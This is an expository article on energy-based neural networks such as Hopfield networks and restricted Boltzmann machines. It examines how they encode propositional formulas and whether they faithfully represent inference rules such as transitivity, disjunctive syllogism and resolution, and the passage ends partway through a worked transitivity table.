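# Energy-based neural networks as logical reasoners: can they faithfully represent rules of inference?

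## Inference rules, energy functions and what counts as faithful

An energy-based neural network is a set of simple connected units in which each combination of unit states has a number, called its energy. As the network runs, its units switch on and off in ways that tend to lower the energy. The physicist John Hopfield published the best-known early design in 1982 as a model of memory. A few years later, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues added randomness in the Boltzmann machine.

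Looking for a low-energy state resembles looking for a situation that meets a list of conditions, and much of logic concerns such situations. Suppose a network's lowest-energy states are exactly the situations in which a set of premises are all true. If the network settles into one of these states, it has found a way for the premises to hold, and one can try to draw conclusions by fixing some units and observing the others. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic logic, have built such networks since the early 1990s. How well these networks respect the classical rules of inference is hard to determine, partly because "the network represents the rule" can mean several things.

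### Statements, valuations and what follows

Propositional logic uses letters to stand for statements that are either true or false. For example, P might stand for "the river floods". A valuation assigns each letter 1 for true or 0 for false. Three letters have eight possible valuations, and thirty have more than a billion.

The words "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then" build longer formulas, whose values depend only on the values of the letters. "P or Q" is true when at least one of the two is true. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it has the same meaning as "not P or Q". A conditional with a false first half is therefore true whether its second half is true or false. This sounds odd at first, but classical logic depends on this definition.

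A valuation that makes a formula true is a logical model of that formula. Premises entail a conclusion when every logical model of the premises makes the conclusion true. A single counterexample is enough to refute an entailment, so checking that the conclusion is true in only some of these models does not establish one.

Entailment determines which conclusions follow from a set of premises, but it doesn't provide a method for finding them. People find them using rules of inference, which allow a step from formulas of one shape to a formula of another shape. A set of rules is sound if it only ever leads to conclusions that the premises entail, and complete if it leads to all of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a rule that permits no steps is sound and a rule that permits every step is complete.

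Three classical rules matter most here.

- Transitivity goes from "if P then Q" and "if Q then R" to "if P then R". If the river floods, the road closes; if the road closes, the school bus does not run; so if the river floods, the school bus does not run.
- Disjunctive syllogism goes from "P or Q" and "not P" to "Q". The keys are in the coat or in the car, they are not in the coat, so they are in the car.
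- Resolution goes from "P or Q" and "not P or R" to "Q or R". Either it is raining or the match is on. Either it is not raining or the groundsman has covered the pitch. So the match is on or the groundsman has covered the pitch.

Resolution looks the least natural of the three rules, but the other two are special cases of it. Removing R gives disjunctive syllogism. The two conditionals of transitivity can be written as "not P or Q" and "not Q or R". Resolving them on Q gives "not P or R", which is equivalent to "if P then R". A table of all eight valuations shows why resolution is sound.

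| P | Q | R | P or Q | not P or R | Both premises | Q or R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 |

The premises have four logical models, and "Q or R" is true in all four. To respect this inference, a network has to treat those four valuations differently from the other four.

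### Energy, settling and clamping

A Hopfield network does this with weights. Each pair of units i and j has a connection of strength w<sub>ij</sub>, the same in both directions, and each unit has a bias b<sub>i</sub>, a fixed push towards on or off. With every unit at 0 or 1, the energy of a state x is

E(x) = −Σ w<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>i</sub> x<sub>j</sub> − Σ b<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>

where the first sum runs over pairs. A unit adds up its bias and the weights from whichever neighbours are on. If the total is positive the unit switches on, if it is negative the unit switches off, and if it is zero the unit can stay as it is. Flipping a unit by this rule changes the energy by minus the size of its total input, so as long as the units take turns the energy never rises, and the network must sooner or later come to rest.

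Two units are enough to represent the conditional "if A then B". One unit stands for A and the other for B, with a weight of 1 between them, a bias of −1 on A and no bias on B. The energy is then A − AB, which equals 1 when A is true and B is false, and 0 in the other three states. Those three states are exactly the logical models of the conditional.

Clamping means holding some units at chosen values while the others settle. When A is clamped at 1, B receives an input of 1 and switches on, which is the inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". When B is clamped at 0, A receives an input of −1 and switches off, which is the inference from "not B" and the same conditional to "not A". When A is clamped at 0, B receives no input and keeps its starting value, which is correct because the premises leave B open. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes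 the same pattern for a conditional in its own networks. It contrasts this with older neurosymbolic systems, which treated "B if A" as a one-way instruction and would turn B off whenever A was off.

A network can come to rest without reaching its lowest energy. If the weight is changed to 3 and both biases to −1, the lowest state has both units on, at energy −1, so the network nominally encodes the premise "A and B". But if both units start off, the energy is 0, and turning on either one alone would raise it to 1. Neither unit changes, so the network stays in a state where its only premise is false. This state is a local minimum, meaning its energy is lower than that of its immediate neighbours. The state with the lowest energy of all is the global minimum.

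The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) adds a second layer and some noise. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced it in 1986 under the name Harmonium. Its visible units, x, carry the propositions. Its hidden units, h, have no assigned meaning and serve to increase what the network can compute. Connections run only between the layers, and the energy, as Tran and colleagues write it, is

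E(x, h) = −Σ w<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>i</sub> h<sub>j</sub> − Σ a<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> − Σ b<sub>j</sub> h<sub>j</sub>

with a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> as the biases of the two layers. Since two visible units have no direct connection, any dependence between A and B has to run through a hidden unit that both of them touch. The energy that counts for a valuation is the lowest one that any setting of the hidden units can give it.

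An RBM visits each state with a probability proportional to e<sup>−E/τ</sup>, where E is the state's energy and τ is the temperature, so it can move to states of higher energy as well as lower. At τ = 1, a state is about 2.7 times as probable as one whose energy is higher by 1. At τ = 0.25, it is about 55 times as probable. The usual way to run the machine is Gibbs sampling. Given the visible units, each hidden unit switches on with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−input/τ</sup>). Each unclamped visible unit then does the same given the hidden units, and the two steps repeat.

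This kind of noise can free a network from a local minimum, but it can also move units out of the correct state. If the two units in the stuck network followed the same formula, each would have a 27% chance of switching on when updated at τ = 1, and less than 2% at τ = 0.25. But at τ = 1, a unit in the correct state would also have a 12% chance of leaving it.

Tran and colleagues prove that Gibbs sampling with the known propositions clamped is equivalent to searching for values of the others that satisfy the formula. The search may fail, and if it succeeds it returns only one logical model, whereas entailment requires the conclusion to hold in every logical model of the premises.

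### What it takes to represent a set of premises

So far the link between units and propositions has been stipulated, with one unit standing for A, another for B, and "on" meaning true. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) defines this link for a wide range of networks, including ones with no energy function.

Their definition has three parts. The first is a mapping from each state of the network to the valuation, or set of valuations, it represents. This mapping must not depend on the hidden units. The second is the set of states the network ends up in, which may be resting points or a cycle that repeats forever. The third is a way of pooling the valuations those states represent. Pooling keeps all the valuations when each state gives a value to every relevant proposition, but keeps only the valuations shared by all the states when each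 state covers only some of the propositions.

Two tests then check whether the pooled valuations match the premises. The network passes the first if there is at least one pooled valuation and every one is a logical model of the premises. It passes the second, which is also required for a semantic encoding, if the conclusions true in every pooled valuation are exactly those the premises entail. For ordinary propositional premises, this means that the pooled set must be the full set of logical models.

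A network that passes the first test but fails the second can still be unsound. For example, the premise "A if and only if B" has two logical models, one with both true and one with both false. A network that only ever settles with both units on passes the first test, because it never settles in a state that breaks the premise. But because it misses the other model, "A" is true in every state it settles into, even though "A" does not follow from the premise.

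Odense and d'Avila Garcez give a network that passes both tests for this premise. It has two units, each with a bias of 2, a connection of −1 to itself and a connection of −1.5 to the other, and both update at once. From both off, each unit receives 2 and switches on. From both on, each receives 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and switches off. The two mixed states lead to both on. So the network has no stable state and alternates forever between the two logical models. They compare it to the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers see alternately as pointing outward and inward. Pooling by agreement would make the example fail, because the two states differ in both units.

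For Hopfield networks, they prove that a network is a semantic encoding of premises in a weighted version of propositional logic if it always ends at a global minimum. They acknowledge that they need this condition because local minima exist. The proof also takes for granted that a network at a global minimum stays there, which depends on how units handle ties. Under the step rule defined earlier in the paper, a unit with an input of exactly zero switches on. With this rule, the network for "if A then B" moves from both units off to B on, then to both on, where it stays. It ends in that state from every starting state, so it behaves like a network for "A and B", even though its energy function correctly represents "if A then B". Letting tied units keep their current state fixes this small technicality, but the example shows that a correct energy function doesn't guarantee that the network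 will behave correctly.

### Why the mapping has to come first

The definition depends on the mapping, and it is empty if the mapping can be chosen freely. Any network with a single resting state passes both tests for any premises if that state is mapped to the set of logical models of those premises, whatever the other states are mapped to. Under a different mapping, the same network would also pass for the opposite premises.

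In the philosophy of mind, Hilary Putnam argued that one can match the states of any physical system to the states of any abstract automaton, so that every object would carry out every computation. John Searle made the same point by saying that the wall behind him runs the word processor Wordstar under a suitable interpretation. D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) discuss Searle's version in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* and mention a simple network that computes either "or" or "and" depending on how one groups its states. Something similar happens with a single unit that switches on only when both of its inputs are on. If on means true, the unit computes "and". If on means false for the inputs and the output, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the unit computes "or".

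The replies to Searle all restrict the mapping. Some philosophers require the physical states to carry information about the outside world. Others require the parts of the system to stand in the same relations as the parts of the computation. A third group requires the computation to be useful to the organism. D'Avila Garcez and Odense favor this last condition for networks, where usefulness could mean helping the network learn its data, but they concede that nobody has yet produced general conditions for an acceptable mapping.

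For hand-built networks, a simple mapping from propositions to units is good enough. Each proposition gets its own visible unit, 1 means true, and the mapping is fixed before anyone looks at what the network does. A mapping this simple cannot perform any inference itself, so whatever logic appears must come from the weights. However, a finite network cannot give a separate unit to each of the unboundedly many atomic statements that premises about "all numbers" can generate. In that case, Odense and d'Avila Garcez use some units to pick out the objects under discussion and others to give the truth value, so the same few units can serve for many statements. Networks that learned their own internal code do not come with such a mapping, so anyone who tests them for rules has to look for the mapping as well.

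### A rule as a premise and a rule in use

Even with a fixed mapping, we have to choose where to represent a rule. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) showed that writing the rule down as a further premise is not enough on its own.

The Tortoise accepts two statements from Euclid: (A) things that are equal to the same are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same. It does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and it challenges Achilles to force it to by logic. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still declines Z. Achilles replies that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise points out that this is another conditional, which Achilles writes down as D, and the same thing happens with E. When the narrator returns some months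 later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps written down and says there are several million more to come.

Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, say that no logician answered Carroll in his lifetime, though his "barbershop" paradox had drawn immediate replies the year before. Philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic. The usual moral, which Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws, is that assumptions alone prove nothing. A system also needs a mechanism for deriving consequences from them.

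An energy-based network shows the difference between a premise and a rule. Suppose it has units A and B and a third unit, C, labelled "if A then B", and that A and C are clamped at 1. If C has no connections, this has no effect on B, whatever C's label. Adding a unit D for "if A and C, then B" would only continue the Tortoise's regress. The regress ends when the weights give a higher energy to the state with A and C on and B off, because B then switches on. The network doesn't need a further premise telling it to apply these weights, since they determine how its units update. Achilles can't carry out his threat that "Logic would take you by the throat", but the network's update rule does carry out the step from A and C to B.

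A stored copy of a rule is poor evidence that a system follows the rule. A network might reproduce the sentence "if P then Q, and P, therefore Q" even if its other states don't fit that pattern. The test is to clamp the premises and see whether the conclusion changes.

### One case and every case of the same form

A rule such as disjunctive syllogism concerns the form of an argument, so it applies to any pair of statements. The weights in the two-unit network, however, connect A to B and don't affect C and D. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this limitation central to their attack on connectionism, the view that networks of simple units are the right model of the mind.

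Their main illustration is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A classical machine, one that manipulates written symbols, has an instruction to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape. The expression "A and B" has "A" as a physical part, and the instruction works on that structure, so it applies to any two expressions, however long or new. A connectionist machine might instead have one node labelled "A and B" with a link that excites another node labelled "A". It makes the right inference, but the first node has no parts, and the labels are only notes for the human reader. Swapping them would not change what the machine does. The design also doesn't require a machine with a link from "A and B" to "A" to have one from "C and D" to "C". An engineer can wire up one or both equally easily.

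Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human reasoning is systematic, in that people who can infer "A" from "A and B" for some statements can do it for others. They named energy minimization as an example of a mechanism that does not respond to the structure of representations, so their criticism applies to the networks described here. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the dispute, presents the challenge as a dilemma. Connectionism is inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture if it cannot explain this systematicity, but if it does so by building a symbol system out of units, it offers no alternative to symbols.

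Smolensky tried to avoid both options in this dilemma. He represented each statement, and each role a statement can play, such as the first half of an "and", as a pattern of activity across many units. A statement is bound to its role by multiplying every number in one pattern by every number in the other. The patterns for all the bound pairs are then added together to represent the whole formula.

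For example, let P be the pattern (1, 0) and Q the pattern (0, 1). Let the first role be (0.6, 0.8) and the second (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles. "P and Q" then becomes the activity 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 over four units. No single unit represents P, but P can be recovered by multiplying each pair of numbers by the first role, number by number, and adding. The first pair gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the second gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is P. The same operation recovers the first half of any "and" encoded this way, including one made of patterns new to the network.

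Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that when a classical machine writes "P and Q" it thereby writes P, so P is present and can have effects, while in Smolensky's code P is not present until something extracts it. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argued that a later version of Smolensky's proposal, in which the patterns encode the tree structures of classical symbols, still does not work.

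Smolensky's explanation of human thought remains open to dispute, but he seems to have the stronger argument about what a network can do. One fixed set of connections can apply a rule to every formula of the right form. Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, however, that networks are not guaranteed to do this. Someone has to choose suitable connections, or training has to find them.

Most logical networks in this field get their generality from a procedure outside the network that takes any formula and returns weights. For RBMs, there is a theorem that such a procedure exists for every propositional formula. The procedure uses the form of the formula, which the finished network cannot access. Fodor and Pylyshyn noticed this about a theorem-proving network of Dana Ballard's, in which the labels affected how the machine was wired but not how it ran. This is not a serious defect if the aim is to get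 correct conclusions from known premises, just as it is not a defect in a compiled program. But a proof about the procedure applies only to networks that the procedure produced and whose weights have not been changed since.

### Three senses of faithfulness

A claim that a network respects a rule can be about the network's energy function, its behaviour when it runs, or what it learned. Evidence for one of these claims can be no evidence for another.

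**Faithful encoding** is a property of the energy function alone. An encoding is faithful if the lowest-energy states, read through a mapping fixed in advance, are exactly the logical models of the premises. For the resolution premises in the table, the four "yes" rows must share the lowest energy, and the other four must have higher energies. One can check this by hand, or prove it for a whole class of formulas, without running the network.

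**Faithful inference** concerns the running network together with the method for reading off its conclusions. The conclusions read off must be exactly those that follow from the premises. The network for "A and B" with a local minimum has a faithful encoding but fails this test, because from a bad starting state it outputs that A is false. The network for "if A then B" can fail even when every state it passes through is a logical model of the premises. If A is clamped at 0 and B starts at 1, the network comes to rest with B on, but B doesn't follow from the premises, so reporting it as a conclusion is a mistake.

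A better method is to assume the opposite of the proposed conclusion. With A clamped at 1 and B at 0, the energy stays at 1, above the minimum of 0, so no logical model of the premises has B false, and B follows. With A and B both clamped at 0, the energy is 0, so B does not follow. The method is exact as long as the true minimum is known, but finding it is hard in a large network.

**Learned faithfulness** requires both of these properties when the energy function is fitted to data, including on premises unlike the training examples. Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry applies fully here, since a network can learn many instances of disjunctive syllogism and still fail on the next one. The problem remains even if training starts from a correct hand-built network. D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that the premises may disappear from such a network as it trains on more data, and that no mathematical guarantee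 prevents this.

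## Turning a formula into an energy function

The energy of the two-unit network for "if A then B" was A − AB, or A(1 − B). Any clause, meaning an "or" of letters and negated letters, can be turned into a similar product. Each plain letter X contributes a factor (1 − X), and each negated letter "not X" contributes a factor X. *Artificial Neural Networks that Learn to Satisfy Logic Constraints* (Pinkas and Cohen, 2017) gives the example "A or B or not C or not D", which becomes (1 − A)(1 − B)CD. This product is 1 when all four parts of the clause are false and 0 otherwise. The sum of the products for a list of clauses is an energy that equals the number of false clauses. It is 0 on the logical models of the list and at least 1 everywhere else.

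Ballard's *Parallel Logical Inference and Energy Minimization* (1986) showed that some inferences reduce to minimising an energy, but its mechanism handled only inferences that use each clause once. A few years later, Gadi Pinkas's *Symmetric Neural Nets and Propositional Logic* gave algorithms that turn any propositional formula into an energy function describing it, so that finding a logical model of the formula becomes finding a minimum of the function. Deciding whether a formula has a logical model is the satisfiability problem.

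Pinkas also converted energy functions into formulas. This is always possible because some states must have the lowest energy, and a list of those states is itself a formula. Even a network with random weights represents some formula, though probably not a useful one.

### Products of three letters

The difficulty with this encoding is that ordinary connections join units in pairs, while a clause with three letters produces a product of three. Take the formula "exactly one of x and y is true, if and only if z is true". Its logical models are the valuations in which an even number of the three letters are true. Writing the values in the order x, y, z, these are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Logical Boltzmann Machines*, work out the energy that Pinkas's approach gives:

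E = 4xyz − 2xy − 2xz − 2yz + x + y + z

It equals 0 on the four logical models and 1 on the other valuations. The pairwise terms could be connection weights and the single-letter terms could be biases, but a network with only pairwise connections cannot include the three-variable term 4xyz.

A network with only three units needs this term. With only biases and pairwise weights, the energies of 000, 011, 101 and 110 always add up to the same total as the energies of the other four states, because each unit is on in two states of each group and each pair is on together in one. So if the first four states share the lowest energy, the other four can't all be higher.

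One solution is a connection that joins three units at once, so that the influence of one unit on another depends on whether a third is on. *Higher-Order Boltzmann Machines* describes networks of this kind, whose energy contains cubic terms. The other solution is to add a hidden unit. For example, the term −xyz equals the lower of the two values that h(2 − x − y − z) takes when h is 0 or 1. If x, y and z are all 1, the lower value is −1, reached when h is 1. Otherwise, the lower value is 0. Multiplying out the expression gives terms with at most two variables, so the network needs only pairwise connections. Pinkas proved that hidden units can always replace higher-order connections in this way, and Pinkas and Cohen give k as the maximum number of hidden units needed to replace a connection that joins k units.

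An RBM is stricter, since it allows no connections within a layer. Applied to the formula above, the exchange removes 4xyz with one hidden unit but leaves three connections between visible units. Tran and d'Avila Garcez remove those with three more hidden units, which gives an RBM with four. Their own method is more direct but also needs four hidden units for this formula.

### Rewriting the formula as exclusive alternatives

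Tran and d'Avila Garcez's method, the Logical Boltzmann Machine, starts by rewriting the formula in strict disjunctive normal form (SDNF). A formula is in disjunctive normal form when it consists of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is an "and" of one or more literals (letters or negated letters). The strict form also requires that no two alternatives can be true at once. "A or B" is in disjunctive normal form but not in SDNF, because A and B can both be true. The equivalent formula "A or ((not A) and B)" is in SDNF.

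The condition matters because each true alternative lowers the energy by a fixed amount, ε. If the alternatives were "A" and "B", the state with both letters true would have energy −2ε, and the two states with only one true would have −ε. The state with both true would then have the lowest energy, so the network would encode "A and B".

For a clause, the rewriting takes out one literal at a time. "A or B or C" becomes three alternatives:

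- A
- not A, and B
- not A, not B, and C

Rewritten this way, a clause with n literals has n alternatives. Listing the true rows of a truth table would also give an SDNF, but with seven alternatives for this clause and 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 in general. Tran and d'Avila Garcez's general formula for the shorter rewriting is wrong because it negates all the other literals in each alternative, when it should negate only the ones already taken out. It would turn "A or B" into "exactly one of A and B". Their worked examples follow the correct pattern.

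The same step works on longer alternatives. Tran and d'Avila Garcez, in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, apply it to "(a and b) or (a and c)". They keep the first alternative and add to the second the condition that the first is false, which simplifies the second to "a, not b, and c". Every propositional formula has an SDNF, because the truth-table method works even when no shorter form is available.

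### One hidden unit for each alternative

Each alternative then gets a hidden unit h, with the energy term

−h(sum of positive literals − sum of negative literals − T + ε)

where T is the number of positive literals and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The "sum of negative literals" adds up the values of the letters that the alternative negates. In network terms, h has a connection of weight 1 to each plain letter, a connection of weight −1 to each negated letter, and a bias of ε − T. The visible units need no biases.

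To prove this, let m be the number of literals in the alternative that are false under a given valuation. Every plain letter that is off reduces the first sum by 1, and every negated letter that is on increases the second sum by 1. The bracket therefore equals ε − m.

If m is 0, the alternative is true and the bracket equals ε, so the term has its lowest value, −ε, when h is on. If at least one literal is false, m is 1 or more and the bracket is at most ε − 1, which is negative because ε is less than 1. Switching h on would then raise the energy, so the term has its lowest value, 0, when h is off.

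Hidden units in an RBM are not connected to each other, so each of these choices is independent of the rest. Exactly one alternative is true in a logical model, and none is true in any other valuation. The minimum energy over the hidden units is therefore −ε on every logical model and 0 everywhere else, which meets the definition of a faithful encoding for any formula that has a logical model. Dividing this minimum by −ε gives the formula's truth value, 1 or 0. Tran and colleagues equate the truth value with −E in their theorem, omitting the minimum and the division, but they include both in their proof.

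### The example in full

The SDNF of "exactly one of x and y, if and only if z" has one alternative for each of its four logical models. With ε = 0.5, the energy terms are as follows.

| Alternative | Energy term |
|---|---|
| not x, not y, not z | −h<sub>1</sub>(−x − y − z + 0.5) |
| not x, y, z | −h<sub>2</sub>(−x + y + z − 1.5) |
| x, not y, z | −h<sub>3</sub>(x − y + z − 1.5) |
| x, y, not z | −h<sub>4</sub>(x + y − z − 1.5) |

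The next table gives the value of each bracket, which is the input to that hidden unit, for all eight valuations.

| x y z | h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | h<sub>3</sub> | h<sub>4</sub> | Formula | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | true | −0.5 |
| 0 0 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | false | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | false | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | true | −0.5 |
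| 1 0 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | false | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | true | −0.5 |
| 1 1 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | true | −0.5 |
| 1 1 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | false | 0 |

In each true row exactly one hidden unit has a positive input, and in each false row none has.

The 2025 chapter by Tran and colleagues misprints the energy function for this network. The printed function contains x + y − z − 1.5 twice and omits x − y + z − 1.5. In a network built from this function, 101 has energy 0 although it is a logical model, and 110 has energy −1, so 110 becomes the only lowest state. The 2021 paper contains the same error. Both publications list the four alternatives correctly, and the chapter's table of energies is also correct.

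Ordinary if-then rules give small networks. "If x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> and not x<sub>3</sub>, then y" has four alternatives: "not x<sub>1</sub>"; "x<sub>1</sub> and not x<sub>2</sub>"; "x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>"; and "x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, not x<sub>3</sub> and y". Only three need a hidden unit, because an alternative with a single literal can be a bias on the visible unit, here a term of 0.5x<sub>1</sub>. Replacing the hidden unit with this bias raises the energy of every state by 0.5 and leaves their order unchanged.

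### When the rewriting explodes

The number of hidden units grows with the number of alternatives, and some formulas need a great many. The standard example is parity, the statement that an even number of n letters are true. The formula in the tables is parity for three letters. Every alternative in a parity formula must mention every letter, because an alternative that left one out would stay true when that letter changed value, even though the change would make an even count odd. Each alternative therefore describes exactly one logical model. There are 2<sup>n−1</sup> of these, so parity on 20 letters needs 524,288 alternatives. This is a limit of the rewriting, and it doesn't prove that every RBM for parity has to be so large.

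A more familiar case is Sudoku, which Tran and colleagues use to introduce logical constraints. Each letter stands for a statement such as "this cell contains a 3". Two completed grids never differ in just one such statement so, by the same argument as for parity, an SDNF of the rules needs one alternative for each completed grid. There are 288 completed grids in the 4 × 4 version that they describe and about 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> in the usual 9 × 9 puzzle.

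When the size is manageable, the network encodes the formula faithfully, but the hard part of the reasoning has to be done earlier, in the translation to SDNF. Once a formula is in SDNF, finding a logical model is trivial, because every consistent alternative describes at least one. To write the 288 alternatives for the small Sudoku, someone must first find every solution to the puzzle.

### Encoding one clause at a time

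Premises often come as a list of clauses that must all hold, which is a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF). Sudoku is easy to state this way. For each cell, one clause requires at least one number, and other clauses rule out each pair of numbers. Tran and d'Avila Garcez translate each clause into its own SDNF, build the hidden units for each, and add up all the energy terms.

This avoids multiplying the clauses out against each other. A list of M clauses on N letters contains up to M × N literals. Each clause becomes at most N alternatives with at most N literals each, so the network's size is at most on the order of M × N<sup>2</sup>. Tran and d'Avila Garcez consider this increase acceptable on current computers, particularly because an RBM can update all the units of a layer in parallel.

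Each satisfied clause now contributes −ε to the energy, and each broken clause contributes 0. A logical model satisfies all M clauses and has energy −Mε, while a state that satisfies only M′ of them has energy −M′ε. If all the clauses can hold together, the logical models are still the lowest-energy states, so the encoding remains faithful. If they can't, some state still has the lowest energy, and only the fact that this energy is above −Mε shows that the state is not a logical model.

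For the formula in the tables, the CNF has four clauses, each of which excludes one of the false rows. With ε = 0.5, the logical models have energy −2 and the other valuations have −1.5, so the gap is still ε. With more clauses, the states that are not logical models no longer all have the same energy. Tran and d'Avila Garcez plot the energy for formulas with 55 clauses and find that it falls linearly as the number of satisfied clauses rises. At ε = 0.5, a logical model of such a formula has energy −27.5, and a state that breaks a single clause has −27.

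Rewarding partial satisfaction helps search. An SDNF encoding gives the same energy to a state that breaks one premise as to a state that breaks fifty, so the energies don't show which is closer to a solution. The clause-by-clause encoding gives lower energy to states that break fewer clauses. The drawback is that far more states may break one clause than break none, and each is only ε worse. For logic, the difference between breaking one clause and breaking none is decisive. A Sudoku grid with one repeated number is wrong, even though its energy is almost the lowest possible.

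Parity is still a problem when working with clauses. By the same argument as before, each clause of a parity formula has to mention every letter, and there are again 2<sup>n−1</sup> of them. CNF translates efficiently, but this applies to formulas that are already in CNF. The usual remedy is to introduce new letters as names for parts of the formula. In Penalty Logic, Pinkas's later system of weighted formulas, the first step is to do this until no piece contains more than three letters. *Representing and Learning Propositional Logic in Symmetric Connectionist Networks* (Pinkas, 1993) gives algorithms that turn any formula into a network in time and space proportional to the formula's length.

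Adding new letters greatly reduces the number of hidden units needed for parity. For 20 letters, let the first new letter be true when exactly one of the first two letters is true, let the second be true when exactly one of the first new letter and the third original letter is true, and so on. This turns the condition into a chain of 18 copies of the three-letter formula in the tables. With the 17 new letters as extra visible units, an RBM needs 72 hidden units, four for each copy. The energy then behaves as it does for clauses. Logical models can reach −18ε, and the lowest energy any other valuation can reach is −17ε.

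### The limits of the theorem

The theorem applies to every formula of propositional logic, as long as the weights come from this recipe and training does not change them. It covers only the energies, so the network can still fail when it runs.

The network in the tables is an example of this if it follows the deterministic update rule of a Hopfield network. In any false row, every hidden unit has a negative input and switches off. The visible units have no biases, so they then receive no input and keep their values. The network stays at whichever wrong valuation it started from. Adding noise lets it leave that valuation, but according to *Improving Connectionist Energy Minimization*, networks of this family are not guaranteed to find a global minimum and may take exponentially many steps to reach even a local one.

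Noise also changes which valuations are most probable. The theorem ranks each valuation by its best hidden setting, but a valuation's probability in a sampling RBM sums contributions from all hidden settings. Hidden units whose alternatives almost match the valuation switch on fairly often, which favors valuations that are close to many logical models without being one. In the three-letter example, with ε = 0.5 and temperature τ = 1, each logical model is only 8% more probable than each false valuation. For parity on five letters, the order reverses, and each false valuation is about 3% more probable than each logical model.

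Tran and d'Avila Garcez multiply the inputs to the hidden units by a "confidence value", c, and show that the two rankings agree as c grows without limit. Setting c = 5 has the same effect as lowering τ to 0.2, and makes each logical model of the five-letter formula about nine times as probable as each false valuation. The theorem holds for any ε between 0 and 1, but the running machine needs weights that are large compared with the noise.

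The theorem does not cover quantifiers ("every" and "some"). When the number of objects is fixed, a quantified statement can be replaced by copies of it, one for each object. Pinkas and Cohen do this for a planning problem with toy blocks, in which any object that moves must be above something. For five objects and six time steps, this rule becomes 30 clauses of six literals each. One literal is true when a particular object does not move at a particular time, and each of the other five is true when that object is above a particular one of the five objects.

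When there is no such limit on the objects, one can limit the length of the proof. Pinkas's *Constructing Proofs in Symmetric Networks* describes a network whose units represent the lines of a proof. The user clamps the desired conclusion in the first row. Propositional constraints require every row in use to be a premise, a copy of another row, or the result of resolving the two rows below it. Given the premises "A", "not A or B or C", "not B or D" and "not C or D", the network can represent a proof of D in seven rows, four of which are the premises. The size of the network grows with the cube of the maximum proof length and in proportion to the number of premises.

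If a proof of at most k lines exists, every global minimum of this network represents one. If the global minima represent no proof, a proof longer than k lines may still exist. Without the bound on length, the problem is undecidable, meaning no procedure can give the right answer in every case.

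## Transitivity, disjunctive syllogism and resolution checked in a Boltzmann machine

The encoding theorem covers every propositional formula but does not address particular rules of inference. In a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, *Paraconsistent Propositional Inference Using Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, McArdle (2021) tested the encoding one rule at a time.

McArdle tests each rule the same way. He joins the premises into one formula, rewrites it in SDNF and builds the energy function with one hidden unit for each alternative and ε = 0.5. For each valuation, he sets the visible units to match and gives every hidden unit whichever value makes the energy lower. The rule passes if its conclusion is true in every valuation with the lowest energy. The test doesn't require running a network, so it checks only whether the encoding is faithful.

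### Transitivity in full

The premises are "if P then Q" and "if Q then R", and the conclusion is "if P then R". McArdle's SDNF for the premises has three alternatives:

- P, Q and R
- not P, Q and R
- not P and not Q

The energy function is therefore

E = −h<sub>1</sub>(P + Q + R − 2.5) − h<sub>2</sub>(−P + Q + R − 1.5) − h<sub>3</sub>(−P − Q + 0.5)

The next table gives the input to each hidden unit for all eight valuations.

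| P Q R | h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | h<sub>3</sub> | Lowest energy | Both premises | If P then R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | true | true |
| 0 0 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | true | true |
| 0 1 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | false | true |
| 0 1 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | true | true |
| 1 0 0 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | false | false |
| 1 0 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | false | true |
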